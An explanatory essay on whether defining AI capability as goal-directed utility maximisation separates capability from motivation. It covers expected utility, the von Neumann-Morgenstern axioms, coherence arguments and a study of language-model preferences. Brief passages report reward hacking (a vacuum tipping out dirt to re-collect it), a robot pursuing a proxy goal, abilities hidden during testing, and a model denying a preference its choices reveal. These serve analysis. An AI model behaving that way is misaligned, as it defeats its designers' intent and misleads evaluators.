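# Defining AI Capability as Goal-Directed Optimisation of a Utility Function, and Whether the Definition Separates Capability from Motivation

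## What the definition says and what it is meant to keep apart

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) often define a machine's general capability as its skill at planning, reasoning and acting to maximise a utility function. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for those that rank better, and the definition does not restrict which outcomes rank highest. Two machines could be equally capable even if one uses its skill to cure diseases and the other to make paperclips. Motivation here means whatever determines which outcomes a system's abilities serve and how fully the system uses those abilities. People who adopt the definition hope to discuss capability without specifying motivation or first deciding whether a machine has anything like a human mind.

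*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) still treats planning and reasoning as optimisation problems, in which a system searches a vast number of possible strategies for the best one. In its account, a system's degree of agency depends on its intelligence, its goal-directedness and its "affordances", the range of actions open to it.

### Agents, policies and expected utility

In their standard textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (1995) described a rational agent as one that "does the right thing". As a first approximation, they took the right thing to be whatever makes the agent most successful, so success must also be defined. The chapter *Intelligent Agents*, from a later edition, defines it in stages.

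An agent is anything that one can view as observing its environment and acting on it. This includes robots, people and thermostats. Russell and Norvig admit that one could even call a pocket calculator an agent that chooses to display "4", though this would not help anyone understand calculators. They offer the notion as a tool for analysing systems and do not claim that it divides the world into agents and non-agents.

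A policy is the rule that says which action an agent takes, or with what probability, in each situation. Russell and Norvig's toy example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, with the policy "if this square is dirty, suck; otherwise move to the other square". In principle, an experimenter could write out the whole policy as a table by trying every sequence of observations and noting the response. The table would describe the agent's behaviour but not the program that produces it, and quite different programs could produce the same table.

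How good the policy is depends on the measure of success. If the vacuum cleaner earns one point for each clean square at each of 1,000 time steps, in a layout it knows, then no other policy has a higher expected score, according to Russell and Norvig. If it also loses a point for every move, the same policy does badly, because the machine keeps moving between two clean squares. A careless measure can also reward the wrong behaviour. If the machine earns points for the amount of dirt it picks up, the best policy is to clean the floor, tip the dirt out and clean it again.

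Some agents can do more than follow fixed rules because they have a world model, which represents what would follow from each action. A world model alone does not determine what the agent should do. Even with a perfect map, the correct turn for a taxi at a junction depends on its destination. The planner takes a goal and uses the world model to produce a policy.

A simpler junction will serve as the example from here on. A robot can go left or right. Going left takes it to a red room with probability 0.9 and to a blue room with probability 0.1. Going right takes it to the blue room with probability 0.8 and to the red room with probability 0.2. Its world model contains these probabilities, and they are accurate. To compare the two actions the planner computes the expected utility of each, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

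EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

If the red room is worth 1 and the blue room 0, going left has expected utility 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and going right has 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2, so the robot goes left. If we swap the two values, the robot goes right.

| Action | Chance of red | Chance of blue | Expected utility if red = 1, blue = 0 | Expected utility if red = 0, blue = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
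| Left | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Right | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The last two columns use the same probabilities and the same rule for combining them. Russell and Norvig note that, in general, an agent with an explicit utility function can make decisions with an algorithm that does not depend on the particular function. This accounts for most of the definition's appeal, because the skill appears to lie in the world model and the planner, and the motivation in a short list of numbers that an engineer could replace.

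Skill here means making the best choice on the available evidence, which doesn't guarantee a good outcome. When red is worth 1, the robot that goes left has chosen well, even though it will still end up in the blue room one time in ten. Russell and Norvig give the example of a man who crosses an empty street and is killed by a cargo door that has fallen off an airliner. He was unlucky, but his decision to cross was sound. Skill is also different from opportunity. If someone bricks up the left-hand corridor, the robot can expect at most 0.2, however well it plans. It can achieve less although it plans as well as before, which is a reason to count affordances separately from intelligence.

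### Where the definition comes from

Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, calls this framework the "standard model" of AI. On this model, a machine is more intelligent the more its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. People supply the objectives and the machine does the rest. Russell traces the idea to Aristotle's remark that we deliberate about means and not about ends. In 1662 Antoine Arnauld accounted for uncertainty by advising people to maximise the expected value of the outcome. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed maximising an internal quantity, which he called utility, instead of money, and in 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory an axiomatic basis. Some early AI research tried to imitate human thinking instead, but the rational approach prevailed. Control theorists, statisticians and economists use similar frameworks.

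The definition comes from a theory of human conduct, and Russell thinks the field went wrong in applying it to machines. He argues that people are entitled to pursue their own objectives, but that machines should pursue ours and remain uncertain about what they are. This is an objection to what engineers build, and it doesn't dispute the definition as an account of skill. Russell even relies on that account, since the danger he describes is a machine that is very good at pursuing a badly specified objective.

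Legg and Hutter's *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) contains some seventy definitions, eighteen of them from AI researchers. Ten of those eighteen mention goals or ends. A typical one is John McCarthy's, which defines intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The other eight don't mention goals or ends. Marvin Minsky, for example, spoke of the ability to solve hard problems, and Roger Schank of getting better over time. A definition from the psychologist C. L. Burt comes close to separating capability from motivation. He called intelligence "a quality that is intellectual and not emotional or moral", and added that testers try to rule out the effects of a child's zeal, interest and industry.

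Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, applies the idea to machines far more capable than people. He defines intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers mean more by it. Derek Parfit, for example, imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except for any that fall on a Tuesday, and thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on whether it is. The man could still plan impeccably around his indifference, and so he could be highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense. Bostrom then introduces the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning an outcome that an agent pursues for its own sake.

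### What the definition was meant to avoid

The definition's users wanted, among other things, to stop comparing machines with human beings. Alan Turing's 1950 test counts a computer as intelligent if an interrogator who asks written questions cannot tell it from a person. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook, compares this with aviation, where the Wright brothers and others succeeded once they stopped imitating birds and studied aerodynamics. Engineers do not judge an aeroplane by whether it could pass for a bird. The chapter adds that human behaviour suits one particular environment, while the standard of rationality is general and mathematically exact.

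*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), which proposes a single score for an agent's performance across many environments, is harsher about Turing's test. A machine can improve its chances by faking typing errors and pretending to be slow at arithmetic. In one contest the judges took a human participant for a machine because they thought no person could know so much about Shakespeare. IQ scores are also unsuitable, because an IQ is a position within a human population and machines may differ from one another by orders of magnitude. Dietrich, Fields and colleagues also worry, in *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, that "human intelligence" is ill-defined and that writers often confuse it with broader aspects of being human. By contrast, an expected utility of 0.9 at the junction is the same figure for a robot, a rat or a person, provided that all three face the same probabilities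 and values.

People can also use the definition without settling disputes about consciousness. John Searle argued that a system could appear intelligent without understanding anything, and Ned Block described a machine that passes Turing's test by looking up every answer in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter reply to both that understanding or consciousness matters to their aim of building powerful and flexible machines only if it makes a measurable difference to performance, in which case a measure of performance will detect it. They add that they are not denying that either exists. They also accept that Block's table would count as highly intelligent if anyone could build one that worked across a wide enough range of environments.

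Bostrom's main target was a third habit, the assumption that a clever machine will want what clever people want. His paper opens with a warning against anthropomorphism. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem vastly different, he writes, but their brains are nearly identical, and their minds are very similar compared with the range of possible minds. He borrows another example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who described old science-fiction magazine covers that showed monstrous aliens carrying off women in torn dresses, as though a creature that had evolved separately would share the artist's tastes. We might still expect an alien to care about food, injury or offspring, because it too would have evolved. An artificial mind need not care about any of these, and its only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

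Bostrom adds that such a machine would be easier to build than one with human-like values. That claim looks less secure now than it did in 2012. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, today's general-purpose systems learn mainly by predicting how texts continue and by producing answers that human raters like. It is at least unclear whether systems that learn this way start out as far from human dispositions as a sand-counter would. The warning against inferring a machine's goals from its ability still holds, and it applies equally to inferring benevolence and inferring ambition.

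### Four questions

Capability and motivation could be separate in several senses, and a yes in one sense does not guarantee a yes in the others.

In the junction example, capability and goals can vary independently, since swapping two numbers sends the same planner the other way. It is less clear that they can if general intelligence involves more than choosing means. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) reports an argument by Müller and Cannon that it does. They imagine a superintelligent Go player and ask which thoughts might occur to it, including that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. The 2021 paper rejects their view. In its examples, a paperclip-maximising AI reasons a great deal, and at one point even reasons its way to giving up its paperclip goal, but every step still serves to increase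 the number of paperclips. If Müller and Cannon are right, however, the definition captures only part of intelligence, and perhaps only that part can vary independently of goals.

An observer cannot always tell capability from motivation by watching what an agent does. A robot may turn right because its utility function favours the blue room, or because it favours the red room and has a faulty world model. Legg and Hutter mention a harder case, an agent that has intelligence but no objective, or no desire to use its intelligence on its environment. They set this case aside because such intelligence would be unobservable and "of no practical consequence". But it may matter a great deal to someone who has to establish what a machine could do before releasing it, because an ability that stays hidden during a test can still come into use afterwards.

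*Are they separate parts of real machines?* They are separate in the junction robot because the example is set up that way. Russell and Norvig point out that a rational agent does not have to work like this. Their vacuum cleaner contains no utility function, yet its behaviour is the best possible by an outside measure. The online essay *measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* explains why the internal layout matters. It asks whether a paperclip maximiser is able to steer towards a world with few paperclips, and suggests that the answer may depend on whether the machine divides into a "goal module" and the rest.

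Words used to describe AI agents can suggest human motives. Russell and Norvig first explain utility as how "happy" a state of the world would make the agent, then replace the word because it does not sound very scientific. Bostrom objects to "drive", Stephen Omohundro's term for tendencies that advanced AI systems will show unless something counteracts them. The word suggests an urge that willpower might resist, and we would not say that someone has a drive to fill out a tax return. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) prefers "unintended instrumental actions" for a similar reason. "Goal" has stayed in use, though it is not obviously freer of human associations. The reinforcement-learning researcher Rich Sutton took up McCarthy's definition in 2016 and asked what a goal is, and whether a thermostat has one. His answer, as Matuschak summarises it in *Rich Sutton*, draws on the philosopher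 Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. A system has a goal, on this account, when treating it as having one is a useful way to understand its behaviour. Whether it has a goal therefore depends partly on its observers, who have so far been human.

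## What a utility function says about a machine

The junction robot has a utility function by stipulation, with red worth 1 and blue worth 0. People, animals and most machines come without such a list. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed how to work out the numbers from an agent's preferences if those preferences obey four rules. Their theorem is a major reason to think that utility functions apply to agents in general, including ones nobody has built yet, but it proves less than people often suppose.

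### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

The theorem concerns preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Both corridors at the junction are lotteries, and a certain outcome is a lottery with only one possible result. Thornley (2023), in *There Are No Coherence Theorems*, lists the four axioms, which in plainer words are these:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them.
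- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance p of X (and otherwise Z) to the same chance p of Y (and otherwise Z).
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between X and Z is worse than Y.

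Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function U such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected U.

To see where the numbers come from, suppose the building also has a green room, and the robot prefers red to green and green to blue. We set U(red) = 1 and U(blue) = 0, then offer the robot a choice between the green room for certain and a door that leads to the red room with probability p and otherwise to the blue one. The robot takes the door when p is 0.9 and the green room when p is 0.3. Continuity guarantees that the robot is indifferent at some p in between. If that p is 0.6, then U(green) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

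We can now use this number to predict choices the robot hasn't yet been offered. A corridor that leads to red or green with equal probability has expected utility 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. The robot should therefore prefer it to a corridor with a 0.75 chance of red and a 0.25 chance of blue. If it doesn't, its preferences break at least one of the axioms, and no utility function over rooms will fit them.

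The 1 and the 0 were arbitrary. If we multiply every value by 10 and add 5, red is worth 15, green 11 and blue 5, and the robot makes exactly the same choices. A utility of 0.6 therefore means nothing on its own, and we can't use such numbers to decide whether a robot gets more out of the red room than a rat does. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Yudkowsky likewise argues that it is meaningless to ask how much utility a person scored in a lifetime, because we could add a million to the total without changing anything else.

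The axioms don't restrict which outcomes an agent can value. The encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory* calls this a minimal account of rationality because it sets aside which desires are appropriate. The axioms also don't determine how much risk an agent should take. Suppose it can save one life for certain or take a 1% chance of saving 1,000. If its utility rises in proportion to lives saved, the gamble has ten times the expected utility, and the agent should take it even though it will save nobody 99 times in 100. *On expected utility* defends that choice. But an agent that prefers to save one life for certain can also satisfy the axioms, as long as it values saving 1,000 lives less than 100 times as much as saving one.

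The theorem derives numbers from preferences, and those numbers need not correspond to a feeling or to anything that causes the choices. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a hospital administrator called Robert, who has a fixed budget and wants only to save as many lives as possible. If Robert accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life, rejects every option above $600,000, and has no options in between, an observer can describe him equally well as pricing a life at $510,000 or at $590,000. Robert himself may find it taboo to put a price on a life, and may just shuffle the budget until he can't see how to save any more lives. The junction robot's numbers do cause its choices, because its planner reads them from a list, but the theorem gives no reason to expect such a list in any other machine.

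### Three things called "the goal"

A machine's goal can mean the objective its designer had in mind, the reward its environment gives, or a goal represented inside the machine. Suppose the junction robot's designer wants it to end up in the red room. She trains it by giving a reward of 1 whenever its camera sees something red. During training the red room also contains the charging point, and the robot comes to rank rooms by whether they have one. Later someone moves the charging point to the blue room and hangs a red poster there. Because the robot's world model is up to date, it turns right, towards the blue room.

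| What counts as the goal | Expected score for left | Expected score for right | Is right the best choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The designer's objective (reach the red room) | 0.9 | 0.2 | No |
| The reward (the camera sees red) | 1 | 1 | Tied with left |
| The goal inside the robot (reach the charging point) | 0.1 | 0.8 | Yes |

If the designer's objective is the standard, the robot has become much less capable, although its planner works as well as before. Capability then includes a willingness to do what the designer wants, which is part of the motivation that the definition was supposed to leave out. If the reward is the standard, a machine gets credit for exploiting its designer's mistakes. Russell and Norvig's vacuum cleaner, which tips dirt out in order to collect it again, would score highly. If the machine's internal goal is the standard, capability becomes skill at achieving that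 goal. That seems right for an agent with a list of utilities, but the vacuum cleaner that follows two fixed rules has no such goal, so the definition gives it no score.

It is especially easy to confuse the reward with the inner goal in language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers often train them with a reward model, which scores answers roughly as human raters would. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) accept that a reward model is a kind of utility, but warn against treating it as the language model's own values.

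The definition under study treats capability as skill at maximising a *given* utility function, which the evaluator supplies, so it doesn't require a choice among the three. This is its most defensible form, but a low score may mean either that the machine can't achieve the goal or that it is pursuing something else.

A designer's objective may not be a utility function. In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, Dennis (2020) distinguishes a utility function, which is a measurable quantity to maximise, from a goal in the ordinary sense. To turn "serve humanity" into a utility function, someone would have to define the good of humanity as a measurable quantity. In AI planning, an older branch of AI that reasons with symbols, a goal describes a state of the world that the machine either achieves or doesn't. A machine with this kind of goal would aim to make enough paperclips rather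 than as many as possible.

We could translate the goal "enough paperclips" into a utility function that equals 1 if there are enough and 0 otherwise, but this can change the machine's behaviour. A planner with the original goal stops once it concludes that there are enough. A maximiser that assigns a 99% probability to there being enough has an expected utility of 0.99, and it will keep counting if another count would raise that to 0.999 without a penalty.

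### Every policy maximises something

So far the utility function has said something definite about the agent, because we fixed the outcomes in advance. If we may choose the function freely after seeing the behaviour, it stops saying anything. Take any policy, and let h be everything that has happened so far and a the next action. Define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

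Suppose a utility function gives a robot 1 point for each right turn at a junction and 0 for any other turn. A robot that always turns right, whatever the rooms contain, maximises this function perfectly, because no other policy can score more. A robot whose motors twitch at random also perfectly maximises a utility function, if that function gives 1 point to every action the robot might take.

The formula needs one correction when a run can end early. Suppose the original policy's first action is to switch the machine off. It scores 1 for that step and nothing afterwards. Another policy that keeps the machine on scores 0 at the first step, but it could then score 1 at each of the next nine steps by doing what the original policy would have done in its place, for a total of 9. We therefore award the 1 only while the whole history up to that point matches the original policy, which then scores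 highest again.

"This machine maximises some utility function" is therefore true of every machine, and even of a brick, which maximises a function that is highest when it stays where it is. If we derive the function from the behaviour we want to assess, the definition can't distinguish more capable machines from less capable ones, because everything gets a perfect score. An observer who tries to infer skill and goal together faces a version of the same problem, which a later section discusses.

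The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem still has content. It applies to choices between lotteries over a fixed list of outcomes, and we have seen how a robot could fail to fit it. The trick function changes the list by counting "turning right after this exact history" as an outcome. *On expected utility* also denies that being representable as a maximiser is trivial in the sense that matters.

### Two repairs and what they cost

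The obvious fix is to make the utility function depend only on outcomes, such as the room where the robot ends up, and not on the actions or history that led to them. We also have to exclude functions that give every outcome the same value, since every policy maximises those. With these restrictions, some behaviour no longer counts as maximising a utility function. For example, if a robot pays a small toll to reach the red room on Mondays and the same toll to reach the blue room on Tuesdays, no function of the room and the money fits both choices.

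This restriction may exclude too much. The robot might be a night watchman whose job is to check the rooms in turn. Many sensible goals, such as keeping a promise or winning a game without cheating, concern the course of events as well as the final state. We could accommodate the watchman by describing the outcomes more finely, as "red room on a Monday" and "blue room on a Tuesday". But with enough detail in the description, any behaviour again fits some utility function. The mathematics doesn't determine which differences between outcomes count, so someone has to decide by judging what the machine might plausibly want.

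The other repair requires the utility function to be simple. A machine that receives one of two signals at each of 100 steps could receive 2^100 different sequences, or about 10^30. No real machine can store a separate response to each, and a utility function that lists the responses would be just as long. An explanation such as "it heads for the charging point" is far shorter.

Simplicity is a poor test of whether behaviour has a goal, however. "Worth 1 for every right turn" is about as simple as a utility function can be, yet the machine it describes may have no goal. Human values are complicated, and Dennis notes that even people who try to express "serving humanity" as a single utility function expect it to be highly complex. A strict limit on complexity could therefore count the robot that always turns right as having a goal and exclude a machine that wanted what people want.

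### The argument from money pumps

Neither repair gives a reason to expect that a capable machine will satisfy the axioms. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* argues for expected utility on the grounds that a good decision rule should consider every outcome an act might bring about and weigh each by its probability. This is a reason to adopt the rule, but it doesn't show what an agent loses by ignoring it. According to coherence arguments, an agent that doesn't behave like an expected-utility maximiser will pursue dominated strategies, which leave it worse off in some respect than an available alternative and better off in none.

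Yudkowsky begins with the example of someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. He is about to receive a slice of mushroom and pays one cent to have pineapple instead. He then accepts a free swap from pineapple to onion, and another from onion to mushroom. He ends up with mushroom again, one cent poorer. If he also paid a cent for each of the other two swaps, he would lose three cents each time he went through the cycle. Philosophers call this a money pump.

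Yudkowsky also shows that an agent can lose goods by trading at inconsistent rates. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she has lost 3 apples and gained nothing.

His example for Independence comes from the Allais paradox, a well-known experiment on human choice. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. No utility function allows both. If nothing is worth 0, the first choice implies

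U($1m) > 0.9 × U($5m)

and the second implies 0.45 × U($5m) > 0.5 × U($1m). Doubling both sides of the second gives 0.9 × U($5m) > U($1m), which contradicts the first.

To turn this into a loss, Yudkowsky imagines a coin toss and a switch with two settings, A and B. On heads the player gets nothing. On tails, A pays $1 million and B gives a 90% chance of $5 million. The switch starts at A. Before the toss, the player has a 50% chance of $1 million under A and a 45% chance of $5 million under B, and pays a cent to move the switch to B. The coin lands tails. A now guarantees $1 million, so the player pays another cent to move the switch back. Leaving the switch at A would have given the same result and saved two cents.

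Yudkowsky is clear that these examples are illustrations and not proofs. He also accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. He claims only that if an advanced AI is much more capable than we are, we probably won't be able to catch it making such mistakes, so it will look to us like a maximiser of expected utility.

### Does coherence lead to goals?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* that none of this shows that a capable machine will have goals in the ordinary sense. He reasons that any behaviour maximises some utility function, and some behaviour isn't goal-directed, so a system isn't goal-directed just because it can be described as a maximiser. One of his examples is the twitching robot, which has no preferences to trade on, so it is hard even to say what exploiting it would mean.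 He adds that a system could have an excellent world model that plays no part in its choice of actions, and so know how to bring things about without trying to.

The *Comment* accepts that the argument is technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah and treats coherence as a pressure towards such behaviour rather than a proof of it. If an agent that already cares about some outcomes keeps losing pennies through circular choices, then it, or whoever trains it, has a reason to remove the inconsistency, and the corrected agent will serve those outcomes more steadily. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also agrees that coherence is consistent with any behaviour, and treats the effect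 of increasing coherence as a separate question.

Defenders of the coherence argument also argue that when developers train a system by scoring the results of its actions, strategies that steer towards the rewarded results score better than strategies that run in circles, so an exotic preference for going in circles would not survive training. This is a good reason to expect goal-directed systems, but it supports Shah's point about the theorem, because it depends on how people train machines. Shah himself thinks that people are likely to build goal-directed systems, but he objects to the idea that mathematics alone guarantees it.

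Thornley attacks an earlier step, arguing that no theorem shows that agents must either maximise expected utility or pursue dominated strategies. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem doesn't concern dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, which use sets of bets that lose money whatever happens, constrain an agent's degrees of belief but not its preferences. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky names as the real argument behind his examples, does concern dominated strategies, but according to Thornley it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

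Completeness is the axiom that Thornley doubts most. Someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and adding a dollar to the egg may still not settle the matter. If she were indifferent, the dollar would tip the balance. Thornley calls her attitude a preferential gap. No utility function can represent it, because the album would have to equal both the egg alone and the egg with a dollar, although she prefers the second of these to the first. (The trick function from earlier would still fit whatever she does. It assigns values to histories of behaviour, while Thornley's claim is about preferences between the objects.)

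Her preferences may leave her open to exploitation. Suppose she can take the egg with the dollar now, or give it up and then choose between the album and the egg alone. Her preferences allow her to give up the first offer and then pick the egg alone, which loses a dollar, though they don't require it. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Under this policy, if she gives up the egg with the dollar, she then takes the album. He argues that, if she knows the coming offers in advance and can reason backwards from them, the policy protects her from every money pump against incomplete preferences and never requires her to act against a preference.

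Some readers replied that the theorems he discusses are real and plainly concern some kind of coherence, but that dispute is partly about a name. The argument about gaps is more substantial, and it matters for the definition of capability. A machine could avoid wasting its resources and still have no utility function over outcomes, so there may be nothing that even a very capable machine maximises. An evaluator can still measure how well the machine does on a function she supplies.

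### How consistent are language models' preferences?

Experiments can test whether an actual machine has preferences that fit a utility function. Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 language models, 18 open-source and 5 proprietary, on 500 outcomes written as short texts, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They repeatedly showed a model two outcomes, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to reply only with "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers into a probability that the model would choose one outcome over the other.

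They then looked for utilities that would reproduce these probabilities. Their method gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for wavering, and sets

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes differ by 1 in average utility and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the better one about 84% of the time. The closer the fitted utilities come to the model's choices on comparisons held back from the fitting, the more coherent its preferences.

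The fit improved steadily with model size. Cycles like the one with the pizza toppings became rare, appearing in fewer than 1% of sampled triples in the largest models, whereas coin flips would produce them in 25%. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the expected utility of its outcomes, even when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves, as with the result of a future election.

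The researchers also tested models on 20 small scenarios in which one situation leads to another with some probability. Larger models tended to value the earlier situations according to where they led, which is consistent with treating those situations as means to an end. The pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". The evidence for consistent answers is strong, at least for models available in early 2025, but there are several reasons to doubt that those answers reflect values. The forced choice can't reveal a preferential gap, because a model that has to reply "A" or "B" can't decline to rank two outcomes. The researchers take greater decisiveness as a sign of completeness, whereas Thornley's test for a gap would be to improve one option slightly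 and see whether the choice shifts. Combining answers from the two orders of presentation can also hide a defect, because a model that always answers "A" comes out as perfectly indifferent.

One of the study's own findings fits badly with coherence. Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, $1,000 now or another sum after a delay of between 1 and 60 months. Its choices closely followed a hyperbolic curve, in which value falls steeply at first and more slowly later, and the curve tended to fit larger models better. Agents that discount in this way tend to change their minds as time passes. Suppose the value of a sum is divided by 1 + t, where t is the delay in months. Then $1,000 now beats $1,500 in a month, which is worth $750. But $1,500 in 13 months beats $1,000 in 12 months, by about $107 to $77. An agent that applied the curve afresh each month would pay a small fee today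 to secure the later payment, and another fee in a year to switch back. The researchers included an immediate payment in every choice, so they didn't test whether models reverse themselves in this way.

It is also unclear which kind of goal the fitted numbers describe. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from many comparisons that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They add that, when asked directly, the model may deny preferring one country's people to another's. The ratio might reflect a value that guides the model, or it might be like Robert's price for a life, which an observer can calculate but Robert doesn't use to make decisions. The researchers did find that simple statistical read-outs of the models' internal activity could predict the fitted utilities, and did so more accurately in larger models. This shows that the models contain the information,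 but not that they use it to choose.

The study comes closest to testing that with a set of open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a museum in Boston. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. That is far better than picking at random from a long list, but the utilities still fail to explain more than a third of the answers. The answers are also only statements about what a model would do.

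## How a planner turns a goal into actions, and whether the two are separate parts

A list of utilities does nothing until a planner connects it to a machine's sensors and motors. The planner works in a loop, and one pass at the junction goes like this:

1. The robot observes. Its camera shows a fork, with a warning lamp shining above the left-hand corridor.
2. It updates its world model. Before it saw the lamp, the robot gave the left-hand corridor a 0.9 chance of leading to the red room. It also knows that the lamp shines 10% of the time when the corridor leads to red and 80% of the time when it leads to blue. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, lowers the chance of red to (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8), or about 0.53.
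3. It generates plans. Here there are only two, left and right.
4. It predicts the outcomes. Left now gives a 0.53 chance of red and 0.47 of blue. Right still gives 0.2 and 0.8.
5. It scores each plan by its expected utility. If red is worth 1 and blue 0, left scores 0.53 and right 0.2.
6. It acts on the plan with the highest score, then starts again with whatever the camera shows next.

The utilities appear only at step 5. A robot that ranked blue first would draw the same conclusion from the lamp and compare the same two plans.

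If the lamp isn't working, the original probabilities apply, and swapping the values of the two rooms sends the robot right instead of left. The swap doesn't change the world model or the search, so capability and goal are separate in this robot by design. This suggests testing other machines by changing only the goal and checking whether they pursue the new one just as well.

### Value iteration

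A route with 50 junctions and two choices at each allows 2^50 plans, or about 10^15. That is too many to compare one by one, so planners need shortcuts. Value iteration, for example, calculates how good each position is, so the robot never has to compare whole routes.

Take a straight corridor with a blue room at one end, a red room at the other, and squares A, B and C in between. Red is worth 1 and blue 0, a run ends when the robot enters either room, and each step of delay multiplies the value by 0.9. The planner gives A, B and C a starting value of 0 and then updates them again and again with

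V(s) = max over actions of 0.9 × Σ P(s′ | s, action) × V(s′)

where s is the current square and s′ the next one. If every move succeeds, this means taking the better neighbour's value and multiplying it by 0.9.

| Pass | Blue | A | B | C | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Further passes don't change the numbers. The robot can now reach the red room from any square by stepping towards the higher number. If we swap the goal and run the procedure again, A gets 0.9, B 0.81 and C 0.729, and the robot walks the other way.

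But we do have to run it again. If we change the worth of the rooms and keep the old table, the robot still walks to the red room. The table mixes facts about the corridor with the goal, and we can't recover either from the numbers alone. For example, B has a value of 0.81 under both goals. If that value fell to 0, the red room might have lost its worth, or someone might have blocked the way from B to C. Many machines learn such values from experience and never store a separate map they could use to recalculate them.

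### How a goal affects what a machine knows

People can mix factual beliefs into a machine's goals before it has learned anything. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that reward functions often combine people's final goals with instrumental goals, which people pursue only because they expect them to help achieve the final ones. A designer who wants her robot to reach the red room might give it a small reward for passing the charging point, because it is on the way. If someone moves the charging point off the route, the robot still earns the reward for going to it, because the designer's outdated belief about its location is built into the robot's objective.

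A machine's goal also affects what it learns. Suppose the junction gains a third corridor that always leads to the blue room. The robot with the red goal has never tried it and gives it an even chance of leading to either room. Since 0.5 is less than 0.9, the robot keeps going left and never finds out where the new corridor leads. If we then change its goal to blue, it turns right, with a 0.8 chance of success, instead of taking the corridor that always works. Its planner works perfectly, but it is worse at the new goal because its old goal gave it no reason to try the third corridor.

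Much of a machine's skill at Go can depend on its goal. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues note in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that the rules fit on one page of code, while playing well takes a large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers. The rules would serve any goal, but the network's judgement of which positions lead to a win would be much less useful to a player who wanted to capture as many stones as possible, win or lose. An engineer could specify that goal in one line of code, but the machine would need extensive retraining to become good at it.

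### Trained networks without a place for the goal

A chess program that searches a tree of moves plans explicitly. A neural network that proposes a move immediately may have learned to do something equivalent, but it does not have to contain a list of plans or a separate score for each one. Bengio and colleagues call this implicit planning.

In policy gradient training, an algorithm makes actions more likely after they have led to reward. A robot might start by turning left half the time. It turns left, finds the red room and earns a reward of 1, and the algorithm adjusts its network so that it turns left 60% of the time. After many trips it almost always turns left. The reward affected the adjustments, but the finished network doesn't look it up when choosing a corridor. If the designer moves the reward to the blue room, the robot's behaviour doesn't change until training resumes. Even then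 it may change slowly, because the robot hardly ever turns right and so rarely finds the new reward.

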